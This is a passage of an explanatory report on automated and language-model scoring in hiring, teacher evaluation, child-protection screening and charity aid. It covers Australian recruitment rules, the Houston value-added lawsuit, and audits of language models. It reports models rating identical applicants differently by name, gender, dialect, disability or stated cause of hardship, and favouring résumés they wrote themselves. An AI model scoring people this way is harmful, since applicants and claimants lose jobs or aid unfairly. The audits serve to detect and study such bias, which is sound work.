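Rebekah Fawcett, deputy secretary of the Community and Public Sector Union, gave a parliamentary committee a more specific explanation. She said that experienced Services Australia staff had lost promotions or permanent posts because their videos or written answers lacked the wording the algorithm searched for. The Canberra Times (2024) reported her evidence in *Public Sector AI Hiring Practices Under Scrutiny in the Australian Public Service* and linked it to the 2020 round. The agency replied that staff made all recruitment decisions and that it did not use AI to screen CVs or assess video interviews. That reply described its practice in 2024 and doesn't establish what the recruitment firm's software did three years earlier.

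The union had also surveyed 1,800 federal public servants, including 640 at Services Australia. About a third of those 640 said they had gone through a recruitment process that included AI, and two-thirds of this group, about 137 people, reported problems with it. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, and a "problem" might be anything from a frozen screen to an unjust rejection.

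The union also argued that these processes disadvantage Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, people with disabilities and people from other cultural backgrounds. This is plausible, but the newspaper's evidence consists of staff comments and includes no selection rates. One Indigenous employee complained that the recruitment firm's list of backgrounds had no entry for Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander people. If so, nobody could have calculated their selection rate from that list.

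Staff also had trouble finding out where agencies used AI. The union told the committee that there was no clear picture across the public service. Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence in the public sector* lists the kinds of AI that Services Australia told the inquiry it was using, which were software for reading forms, handling calls and answering customers' questions. The list does not include recruitment, but Services Australia's *Consideration of Recruitment Tools, Vervoe and CriteriaCorp* (2024), a paper for its internal ethics committee, mentions a pilot in which the agency had already used Vervoe, an AI scoring tool.

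With Vervoe, the agency's own staff write the questions and mark a set of completed answers as good, medium or poor. The tool learns from these marks and scores everyone else. Staff then check a sample, perhaps 20 of the highest-rated answers, 20 of the lowest and some from the middle. The agency switched off a feature that took account of how quickly candidates responded, and promised never to use one tool as the only assessment. These arrangements give the agency more control over the standard than it seems to have had in 2020, but the tool will also learn any prejudice in the staff's marking. To guard against this, the agency included men, women and a member of its diversity team among the markers.

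On a self-assessment form for the same tools, Services Australia (2025) stated that they would affect at least 10,000 people and that candidates could not opt out of the assessment if they wanted the job. The agency left blank the spaces for the type of model, its measured performance and any known bias. It described the project as at the planning stage, which may explain the gaps, but it also mentioned the earlier pilot.

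### What Australian agencies must now do

The Merit Protection Commissioner first responded with advice. The Commissioner's 2022 *Guidance material for using AI-assisted and automated technologies in public sector recruitment* reports that 15 of 66 agencies had used such tools in the previous year. Most agencies that had stopped using them said the tools hadn't worked as intended. The guidance advises agencies to ask vendors for long-term evidence, including tests with First Nations people and people with disabilities, and to be careful with research that vendors have paid for. It also discourages "hard screening decisions", in which one automated test eliminates a candidate, and suggests running a new tool alongside the old method. Running both in 2020 might have exposed the problem before anyone lost a promotion, because a panel could have interviewed some of the people the tests rejected.

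Agencies must follow the Australian Public Service Commission's *Principles for agency use of AI in Recruitment*, published in April 2026, and make sure that the recruitment firms they hire do too. In job adverts and candidate packs, an agency must disclose which AI tools it will use, and how and when. Before it introduces a new tool, the agency must complete an impact assessment, a written examination of the risks and how to deal with them. It must then regularly check the tool for accuracy and unintended bias. AI must not make the final decision, and where a tool helps with shortlisting, the selection panel should moderate the results or review a random sample.

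The rule about the final decision adds little by itself. Services Australia says its staff already made every decision, but a manager who chooses from a pool never sees the people whom a test removed earlier. The random sample is a better safeguard if it is large enough. Suppose a tool is wrong about 2 per cent of the people it rejects. A panel that reviews 50 rejected applications has a 36 per cent chance of finding no mistakes, and it would have to review about 150 to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. The principles call for a "sufficiently robust" sample but don't set a size.

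They also don't set a measure of bias or require agencies to publish their test results, whereas New York City makes employers publish impact ratios for some hiring tools. An Australian candidate will know that software scored her application, but not whether it tends to score people like her lower. Only uses that an impact assessment identifies as high-risk go to a central review committee. A parliamentary inquiry had asked the government in February 2025 to class all AI for hiring and promotion as high-risk, according to iTnews' *HR uses of AI may be classified "high-risk" in Australia*.

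The Commissioner's powers have changed more. In the reviews of the 2020 round, the committees could compare candidates but not judge the process that had selected them. For jobs advertised since 1 April 2025, the Merit Protection Commissioner (2025) can review a whole selection exercise, and can start a review without a complaint. She could therefore examine a bulk round even if none of the people it rejected had a right to apply for a review. The old and new systems run side by side until the end of 2026. Discrimination law has so far played little part. The law firm Holding Redlich notes that Australia has no reported case about bias in AI hiring tools, while US courts are hearing some, including one against the software company Workday.

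### How Houston scored its teachers

Houston's school district began using a "value-added" model in the 2011–12 school year. Such a model tries to estimate how much a teacher adds to pupils' learning from the growth in their test results, so that a teacher isn't penalised for teaching a class that started behind. The district bought its scores from the software company SAS, which calls its product EVAAS.

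The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) explains the calculation in outline. SAS compared the average growth of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how far the result might be off by chance:

index = (average growth of the teacher's pupils − state average) / standard error.

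An index of 2 or more earned the rating "well above"; one from 1 up to 2 earned "above"; one between −1 and 1, "no detectable difference"; one from −2 up to −1, "below"; and anything lower, "well below".

Two teachers whose pupils gained 3 points less than average could receive different ratings. If the standard error is 2 points for the first teacher, her index is −1.5 and she is rated "below". If it is 1.2 points for the second, perhaps because she has more pupils, her index is −2.5 and she is rated "well below". The index reflects both the size of the shortfall and how precisely it was estimated. The real calculation had many more layers than this example. An expert for the teachers, named in the court record as Rothstein, pointed out that −1.99 and −2.01 are practically the same result but fall into different categories.

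For several years pupils' performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. In 2012 the district made low value-added results a reason for not renewing a contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Only 20 to 25 per cent of them left in each school year from 2011–12 to 2013–14, far fewer than the goal required. The union identified 12 members on permanent contracts whom the district had moved to dismiss over low scores. All of them resigned, retired or accepted another post without a termination hearing.

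A teacher who wanted to contest her score had only a general description of the method, a list of her pupils and the share of their teaching that counted as hers. SAS kept its equations and code secret even from the district, which admitted that it did not audit the scores. Rothstein had much more access to the code than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores.

The district also would not promptly correct a mistake that somebody found. It said it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change every other teacher's report. A teacher would have needed the data behind everyone else's scores to be sure of her own.

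### The court's reasoning and the settlement

The union and individual teachers sued in 2014. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bars a state from taking a person's property without due process of law. Judge Stephen Smith held that teachers under contract have a property interest in their jobs, and that the district's policies threatened that interest seriously enough for the teachers to seek an injunction before being dismissed. Due process therefore required the district to give a teacher its reasons in enough detail for her to show any error.

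Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after drug tests. The samples no longer existed, and an appeals court decided that the controllers should have had a chance to test them independently and that a description of the laboratory's methods was not enough. Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because a drug test is a routine procedure that another laboratory can repeat, while experts still disagreed about value-added scores.

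His ruling in May 2017 concerned only whether teachers could check that SAS had calculated their scores correctly. He rejected their other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to use. The teachers had argued that the model was biased according to the type and size of the classes they taught, and Education Week (2017) reported that teachers of English-language learners and of high-achieving pupils were at risk of lower scores. The court never decided whether the model was biased, because Smith held that even if the criticisms were right, the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results.

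The two sides settled the due process claim in October 2017 instead of going to trial. Education Week reported that the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify, and to pay $237,000 in legal fees. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The American Federation of Teachers considered value-added dismissals in Houston effectively over, since the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. Community Impact's *Houston ISD adopts state approved teacher evaluation system in response to lawsuit* (2023) reports that new managers introduced a different evaluation system after a 2023 state takeover, the union sued again, and within weeks the board adopted a state-approved system.

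### Trade secrets and the two remedies

Houston's lawyers argued that due process did not entitle teachers to put SAS "out of business" by exposing its trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, because a company may spend years developing a model that a competitor could copy in a day, and some vendors would stop selling to public bodies if every sale meant publishing their code.

Smith replied that SAS could keep its code secret, but the district still owed teachers due process. If the district could not provide that while using a secret model, it had to stop using the model for dismissals. A buyer therefore needs to resolve the secrecy problem before it signs a contract. A district could, for example, require that an independent expert be allowed to rerun any disputed score under a confidentiality agreement. However, the expert would also need the test results of thousands of other pupils,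 which schools have to protect for reasons unrelated to trade secrets.

Commercial secrecy affects the Australian tools as well. The public version of the Vervoe paper has passages blacked out under section 47G of the freedom of information law, which covers business information. Under the 2026 principles, agencies hiring a recruitment firm should make sure it can explain how its tools work, but that explanation goes to the agency, and candidates get only the general description in the advert.

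The Australian committees could avoid the question because they were judging the candidates, not the software. They usually finished within 8 to 12 weeks and could give the job to the better candidate. The Houston teachers waited three years for a ruling that did not determine whether any of them taught well. But their settlement protected teachers across the district, while the committees changed 11 of 747 promotions. The teachers' constitutional claim also depended on having a job to lose, so it would not have helped someone denied a first teaching post because of a secret score.

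A fresh decision needs evidence that does not come from the tool. The committees had referees' reports and could interview people. For Houston's teachers, the obvious alternative was classroom observation, but the teachers alleged that the district made supervisors align their observation ratings with the value-added scores. The district denied having such a policy. If the teachers were right, a panel that used those ratings would still have been relying on the disputed scores.

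## Language models reading job applications: a Texas school district

The Houston settlement did not help people applying for a first teaching post. If a language model rates their applications, there may be no formula to disclose, but outsiders can still test the model with a correspondence audit. They submit applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually the name. If the decisions differ consistently, the signal must be the cause.

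### Eight versions of each application

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues applied this method to real applications for teaching jobs. Through a public records request, they obtained 1,373 applications to a large public school district in Texas and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and recorded video answers to interview questions. The researchers built the screening tool themselves, as an example of what an employer could easily set up. As far as they know, the district does not use algorithms to evaluate applicants.

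Speech-recognition software transcribed the video answers. For each applicant, the researchers gave a language model the job requirements, the résumé and the transcript. They asked it for a written summary and several ratings from 1 to 5, including an overall rating from "definitely do not hire" to "definitely hire".

They first compared how often the real applicants in each group reached a given rating, and the differences between groups depended on the cut-off. Black and Hispanic applicants received a 5 more often than White applicants, but White applicants more often received at least a 4, and nearly equal shares of each group received at least a 3. These estimates were imprecise, and this kind of comparison can't separate bias in the model from real differences in qualifications.

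The correspondence audit rules out the second explanation. The researchers made eight synthetic versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). They changed the name, title and pronouns, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. They kept the work history and the substance of the interview answers the same. As a check, they asked the models to state each candidate's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90 per cent of the time.

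The audit covered eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. On average, the models rated female versions of an application moderately higher than male ones. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than White ones, although this difference varied more between models. These differences run in the opposite direction to what critics of hiring software usually expect, but they are still unequal treatment, because applicants with the same record received different ratings.

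The researchers repeated the audit with GPT-3.5, whose disparities were about average, to find out whether the wording of the instructions was responsible. The pattern persisted in every variant they tried. In one, another model translated the instructions into a foreign language and back, which changed the vocabulary but kept the meaning. Others dropped the written summary, left out the interview transcripts, or told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance. The researchers also replaced the district's name with that of a mostly White district in West Virginia, in case the model was matching teachers to pupils by race.

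This failure matters because telling a model to be fair is the easiest remedy a school could try. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks with a similar result. Simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the researchers added realistic context, and interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

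Gaebler and colleagues also removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of identity from the real applications, but the ratios between the groups' success rates changed relatively little. With the names gone, the remaining differences must have come from qualifications or from other clues in the text. Enough clues remained for a simple statistical model to predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately from the redacted documents. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports the same problem in a test of nine models on 620 artificial résumés. Even with the listed languages held constant, the prose revealed the candidate's background about three-quarters of the time.

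### How the bias changed direction

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest audit of this kind, compares language models with a well-established human baseline. In 2004 the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that employers in Boston and Chicago called back fictitious applicants with White-sounding names 50 per cent more often than those with Black-sounding names. A later experiment at 108 large US companies found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points within the same employer. The audit followed the design of that later experiment but used 14 language models in place of employers.

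They took about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of candidates for each, which gave 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model saw one profile at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The researchers calculated

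gap = (share of White-named profiles with a yes − share of Black-named profiles with a yes) × 100.

A pair in which both candidates get a yes adds one to each side of the subtraction, and a pair in which both get a no adds nothing to either. Only pairs with different decisions affect the result. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate gets a yes, c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and N the total number of pairs, the formula becomes

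gap = (b − c) / N × 100.

For GPT-3.5, the oldest model, this is (953 − 443) / 24,024 × 100, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. The table shows five of the 14 models.

| Model | Release | Only White-named candidate gets a yes (b) | Only Black-named candidate gets a yes (c) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
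| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

The same pairs show whether a gap could be due to chance. If names made no difference, the pairs with different decisions should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

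Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5's value is about 186, so its gap is almost certainly real, but GPT-5.4-mini's is about 0.6, so its gap could easily be due to chance.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine gaps were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The results for gender were similar, with GPT-3.5 favouring men by 1.92 points and 10 of the 12 later models tested favouring women, by up to 5.80 points.

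Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train prejudice out of their models first overshot and have since come closer to neutral. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and they included only one model from 2023. Gaebler and colleagues' audit also complicates this explanation, because the version of GPT-3.5 they used favoured women and minority applicants. The two teams may have used different versions, and they set different tasks. Gao's team asked for a one-word decision on a short profile, while Gaebler's asked for a summary and ratings of a full application. A school therefore can't assume that a published result for a model will hold for its own use of that model.

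These gaps are also small by the usual legal measure. GPT-3.5 accepted about 91 per cent of all profiles, which gives Black-named candidates an impact ratio of about 0.98, far above the 0.8 rule of thumb. The gap looks larger in the rejection rates, which were about 10 per cent for Black-named profiles and 8 per cent for White-named ones.

Unlike the chat models in these audits, some screening software converts the job advert and each résumé into lists of numbers and ranks the résumés by how closely they match the advert. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan in which models used for this kind of ranking favoured White-associated names in 85 per cent of cases. An employer that buys a finished product may not know which method it uses.

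The direction of bias can also depend on what the model is asked to do. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and found that they were 14 per cent more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but that most recommended lower pay for women. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent, whether it played a regular recruiter or a senior human resources expert. One of the five, GPT-4o-mini, had favoured women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' test of interview decisions.

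Names explained only part of the salary gap. Keita and colleagues had also given the male versions phrases such as "technical lead" and the female versions phrases such as "people manager", to imitate how people often describe men and women. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the phrases accounted for the rest.

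### What a name test cannot see

Changing only the name makes a correspondence audit convincing, but it also limits what the audit can find. If a model marks down an applicant's way of speaking, it will mark down all eight versions of her application equally, and the comparison will show no bias.

Törnberg's *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of this. It reports two experiments on 19 models. The first changed only the names in biographical texts, and every model rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names, by 3 percentage points on average. The second presented the same content in standard American English and in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Every model rated the African American English version as less hireable, by 31 points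 on average. The gap in ratings for sounding professional was 77 points.

The dialect texts were short introductions and messages, and many applicants would avoid dialect in a written application. But they might well use it when answering questions on video, and the Texas tool passed transcripts of those answers to the model. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to test for and left others largely alone. If so, passing a name test is weak evidence that a model treats dialect fairly. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias grows when a model compares texts directly, as a tool that ranks applicants might.

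If the speech-recognition software misheard some accents more often than others, the transcripts could make applicants with those accents seem less coherent. Gaebler and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the transcription, and any errors would appear in all eight versions, so comparing the versions would not reveal their effect. They also did not give the models the videos, so the audit provides no evidence about tools that judge a candidate's face, voice or manner.

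The audit also could not detect a preference for certain universities. The researchers replaced every college with one of three similarly ranked Texas universities, chosen at random, because a historically Black college or a women's college can signal an applicant's race or gender. This helped isolate the effect of names but removed a likely source of bias. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 research which found that models still favoured candidates from prestigious institutions even after training had reduced demographic bias. Attending a prestigious university may be some evidence of ability, but it also reflects who could afford to go.

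The evidence suggests that language models penalise disabled applicants. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, gave models candidates with the same qualifications, experience, gender and race. The models consistently favoured those who said they had no disability, even over those who declined to answer. An employer could avoid this problem by keeping answers to equality questions out of the model's input, but this wouldn't help if the rest of the résumé revealed the disability. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it listed disability-related awards.

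A name test can't detect a penalty for career gaps either, because every version of an application has the same work history. Such a penalty could affect parents, carers and people who have been ill. Asking a model about career gaps would not reliably reveal one, since its answer may be favourable even if it gives a lower rating to a résumé with three missing years. Researchers would have to compare its ratings of otherwise identical applications with and without a gap, much as they do with names.

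A newer kind of advantage has no obvious link to ethnicity or gender. Xu (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models favour résumés they wrote over those written by people or other models, even when the quality is the same. In simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. Applicants who can't afford a popular AI service, or don't know that the employer uses one, could be at a disadvantage that a comparison of names would not detect.

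### Whether a human reviewer corrects the bias

Employers often respond to such findings by promising that a person will make the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with 528 people in the United States, recruited online. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were White, two equally qualified candidates were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Anyone who avoided the fifth therefore had to choose two from one group and one from the other.

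Without AI advice, participants favoured the White candidates 49 per cent of the time for well-paid jobs. The researchers then added recommendations presented as coming from an AI system. When the recommendations supported only the two White candidates, participants favoured the White candidates 90 per cent of the time. When the recommendations supported only the other two, that figure fell to 9 per cent. In a milder version based on the behaviour of real models, the recommendations favoured White candidates 74 per cent of the time and participants did so 75 per cent of the time. Even people who considered the advice poor or unimportant often followed it.

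The study's design made the advice unusually influential. The four serious candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the recommendation to break a tie. They also had little time and weren't choosing their own future colleagues. Experienced recruiters might be more likely to reject the advice when one candidate is clearly better. But recruiters often have to choose between closely matched candidates, and advice that consistently favours one group in those decisions is enough to disadvantage another.

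Evidence from child protection appears to point the other way. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have used a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. At the time of the study, it predicted whether the child would be reported again or placed in foster care. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. They calculated that the gap between the shares of Black and White children investigated would have been 20 percentage points under that policy, compared with 9 in practice.

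After the county supplied corrected data, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations and found the same main result.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
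| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, since some differences in investigation rates may reflect real differences in risk. In the first analysis, the score alone had appeared more accurate than the workers. The corrected data reversed this result, and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell which was more accurate.

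The Allegheny results contrast with those of the hiring experiment partly because the studies made different comparisons. Wilson and colleagues compared people who had AI advice with people who had none, and found a large change. On that measure, the Allegheny tool hardly changed the racial gap, which went from 7.8 points to 7.1. Cheng and colleagues compared people who had advice with the advice itself. On that measure, even the participants in the hiring experiment slightly reduced the most extreme bias. When the AI favoured White candidates every time, they did so 90 per cent of the time. The real difference is that the Allegheny workers departed from the score much more often.

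Call screeners had good reasons to depart from the score. Participants in the hiring experiment knew only what was in the résumés, whereas a screener knew what the caller had just alleged, which the score did not properly take into account. Cheng and colleagues observed one case in which a family had the maximum score of 20 because of its long history with public services. The caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and a home investigation would achieve nothing. Several workers believed that the tool scored families who relied on public services too high and those who could pay for private help too low. Correcting for this would narrow the racial gap even if a worker never considered race.

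The order of work probably also helped. Caseworkers gathered information and made their own recommendation before they ran the tool, and a supervisor then reviewed the case. In the hiring experiment, people saw the résumés and the AI's advice together and decided alone. Cheng and colleagues could not separate these influences. They also interviewed only 13 workers, about three years after the decisions in their data.

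*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a stronger test, a randomised trial in another US county. Teams of child-protection workers had access to a similar score for some of the 4,681 cases and not others. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children whose cases came with the score, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. With the score, teams also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, without a detectable increase in harm, but only 4 per cent of the children in the trial were Black. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers and the tool together did better than the tool would have done alone, and suggest this was probably because the workers had additional information and discussed cases as a group. Fairness improved more in larger teams.

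Reviewers' experience may also affect how independently they judge. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that newer workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of colleagues who had done the job before the tool arrived. If experienced staff leave, an agency could gradually lose much of the independent judgement in its human review, even with the same review rules.

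A school could copy some of these conditions by having staff rate applications before they see the model's ratings and then discuss disagreements as a group. References, interviews and trial lessons would give staff information that the model lacks. But schools usually collect this evidence only for shortlisted candidates, so it would not help anyone the model had already rejected.

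## Language models judging requests for aid and records of care

A hardship fund that receives more appeals than it can pay could use a language model to rate each appeal or suggest how to divide the week's money. A council could use one to summarise case notes for the social workers who decide what care to offer. A summary can influence how much help a person seems to need, even though it contains no score or recommendation. Researchers have tested both uses with the same method as the hiring audits, changing only a name or gender.

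### Six hundred appeals for money

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 language models on short appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. Lukk wrote the appeals by hand after analysing the typical length, content and causes of need in about 1.3 million GoFundMe crowdfunding campaigns. The appeals cover 15 situations, five for each kind of need. Each situation has five versions that explain the hardship differently, and each version appears with names signalling every combination of four racial groups and two genders, for a total of 600 appeals. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked appeals in sets, and divided $10,000 among the appeals in a set.

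The purpose of some of these tests was obvious. For example, a model might receive four copies of an appeal from a woman who is two months behind on rent after a car accident. The copies differ only in the woman's name, which is Emily Johnson, Aisha Washington, Maria Reyes or Young Kim.

In a disguised test, each name comes with a different situation. Emily Johnson might have lost her job after months of poor sales, while Aisha Washington has had the car accident and the other two women are behind on rent for other reasons. One such set can't reveal bias, because Emily may have the stronger case. Lukk therefore rotated the names across four situations, labelled A to D in this pattern.

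| Set | Listed first | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, A | Black, B | Hispanic, C | Asian, D |
| 2 | Black, C | White, D | Asian, A | Hispanic, B |
| 3 | Hispanic, D | Asian, C | White, B | Black, A |
| 4 | Asian, B | Hispanic, A | Black, D | White, C |

Across the four sets, each racial group appears once with each situation and once in each position. The effects of situation and position therefore cancel out when Lukk averages the results for each group.

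### Different formats, different bias

When the models rated appeals one at a time, they slightly favoured minority claimants over White ones, by 0.09 points for Black, 0.06 for Hispanic and 0.05 for Asian claimants. When they ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants came an average of 0.067 places behind White ones. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places behind, which could be due to chance, and there was no clear difference for Black claimants. Only Asian claimants clearly went from an advantage to a disadvantage, and both were small.

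Lukk argues that format differences can explain why hiring audits disagree about the direction of bias. They can only be part of the explanation, because several earlier audits that rated applicants one at a time found penalties for minorities.

The format made a larger difference when the models divided money. In transparent tests of race or gender, the typical model gave every claimant an equal share in every set. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which did so in about a third of the sets that varied race. In disguised tests, the typical model divided the money equally in 2 per cent of the race sets and 28 per cent of the gender sets. The average race gap rose from $36 to $121, and the gender gap from $25 to $102.

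The $121 is about 5 per cent of an average award of $2,500. It does not show that minority claimants lost money, because the calculation ignores direction. A model that favours White claimants by $100 has the same gap as one that favours Black claimants by $100. Some of the $121 may also be noise. If awards varied by about $500 for reasons unrelated to race, comparing 120 awards in each of two groups would produce a gap of about $50 on average, even if the model ignored race. This kind of noise cannot arise when the model gives equal shares, so the increase from $36 to $121 probably overstates how much bias the transparent tests missed.

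### The reason for the hardship

The explanation of the hardship affected awards much more than the name did. In one of the rent appeals, the writer has lost most of her working hours because she has no car. One version doesn't explain why she has no car. In the others, she had an accident, ignored engine trouble until the car broke down, crashed while driving drunk, or crashed while driving drunk and has since started counselling. In every version she is two months behind on rent and facing eviction.

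When the models divided $10,000 among five such versions, appeals with an outside cause, such as the accident, received $469 more on average than those in which the writer had made an ordinary mistake. Appeals with an ordinary mistake received $691 more than those with a stigmatised cause such as drunk driving. Mentioning a step such as counselling in an appeal with a stigmatised cause raised the award by $795 on average, or roughly $590 without Grok 4.20, which raised it by $3,508. These differences are about four to seven times the race gap in the disguised tests.

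The wording of the instructions also affects the size of the penalty. In the main tests, Lukk asked the models to judge "funding priority". In a smaller test with disguised sets, the median gap between outside causes and ordinary mistakes was $165 with this wording. It rose to $280 when the instructions defined priority as who would benefit most, and to $381 when they defined it as who was most deserving. A charity that added such a phrase only for clarity could therefore increase the penalty considerably.

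People tend to judge in the same direction as the models. Surveys in Western countries have found that the public considers welfare claimants more deserving if they had little control over their hardship. Judgements also depend on how needy and grateful claimants seem, whether they have contributed to society, and whether they belong to the same group as the person judging. But Lukk did not ask people to divide money among these appeals, so it is unclear whether the models penalise mistakes more or less heavily than people would.

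### Whether a charity should want this judgement

A charity might have reasons to consider why someone needs help. Its donors may expect it to, and the cause can affect how long the help will last. For example, someone who has started treatment for a drinking problem may be less likely to fall behind on rent again.

But an eviction-prevention fund prevents the same eviction whether the tenant had an accident or neglected her car. Applicants also write their own explanations, which a small charity can rarely check. A model that rewards the right explanation will favour people who know what to say, or have an adviser who does, over those who are candid about their mistakes. It would also give less to people whose hardship comes from addiction, who may need help as much as anyone. Lukk expresses strong concern about models penalising people for stigmatised causes of hardship, and scores the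 models' agreement with public attitudes only to describe their behaviour.

Making a model copy human judgement accurately is also difficult. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, gave models the questions that 150 people had answered about whether their share of pirate treasure was acceptable. The models matched individual answers only 55 to 67 per cent of the time, and were more likely than people to insist on divisions in which nobody would prefer someone else's share. Two models trained on the human answers mostly learned to give the most common answer. A model trained on a charity's past decisions might likewise learn the caseworkers' usual response and miss the exceptions they made for unusual cases.

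A charity would do better to decide for itself whether the cause of an applicant's need should count, and to tell applicants what it decides. If the cause should not count, staff could remove the applicant's explanation of it before the model reads the appeal, while keeping facts such as lost income. They could then check the tool by changing only the explanation in a few appeals and comparing the awards.

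### A second test with five newer models

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) examined whether the change of direction between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For each field, they combined 12 artificial applications or patient cases with the 40 names from Lukk's study. The models rated the applications or cases one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked them in sets of four, with ties allowed.

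The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering three fields, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants compared with White ones, and women with men). None of the differences remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

A study can also find no effect because it is not sensitive enough to detect one. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the triage rankings and tried to detect them. They measured a gap of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. They also calculated whether their results excluded effects as large as Lukk's.

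| Effect found by Lukk | Excluded in hiring? | Excluded in lending? | Excluded in triage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advantage of 0.090 points | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ranking penalty of 0.067 places | Yes | No | No |

The study does not rule out smaller effects. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than White applicants' in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending, each about half of Lukk's figure. Both differences would have been significant without the correction. In an exploratory test of two models, switching on step-by-step reasoning reduced the hiring advantage from 0.075 points to 0.009, so whether a charity uses that setting may matter.

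The result for hiring rankings depended on 12,000 ranked applications that the researchers added after seeing their first estimate. Any gap between Black and White applicants is probably smaller than 0.052 places. But the penalty in Lukk's study fell on Asian claimants, so the hiring result does not directly rule out the same penalty for Asian applicants. Lukk's ranking test also forbade ties, and the hiring study does not cover tools that do so.

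Vohra and Ravikiran also gave their five models Lukk's original appeals. The estimates again suggested an advantage in rating and a penalty in ranking, but both were too uncertain to rule out chance. Something about charitable appeals may therefore produce the pattern, so a charity can't assume that the mostly reassuring results from hiring apply to its own work.

An application's position in the list mattered at least as much in these estimates as the applicant's race or gender. The first application listed gained 0.11 places on average, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 standard deviations for the largest demographic effect in the rankings, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. A charity can easily correct for position by shuffling the applications, running the ranking several times and averaging the results. If it always listed them alphabetically,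 the same surnames would benefit every time, and surnames are not spread evenly across ethnic groups.

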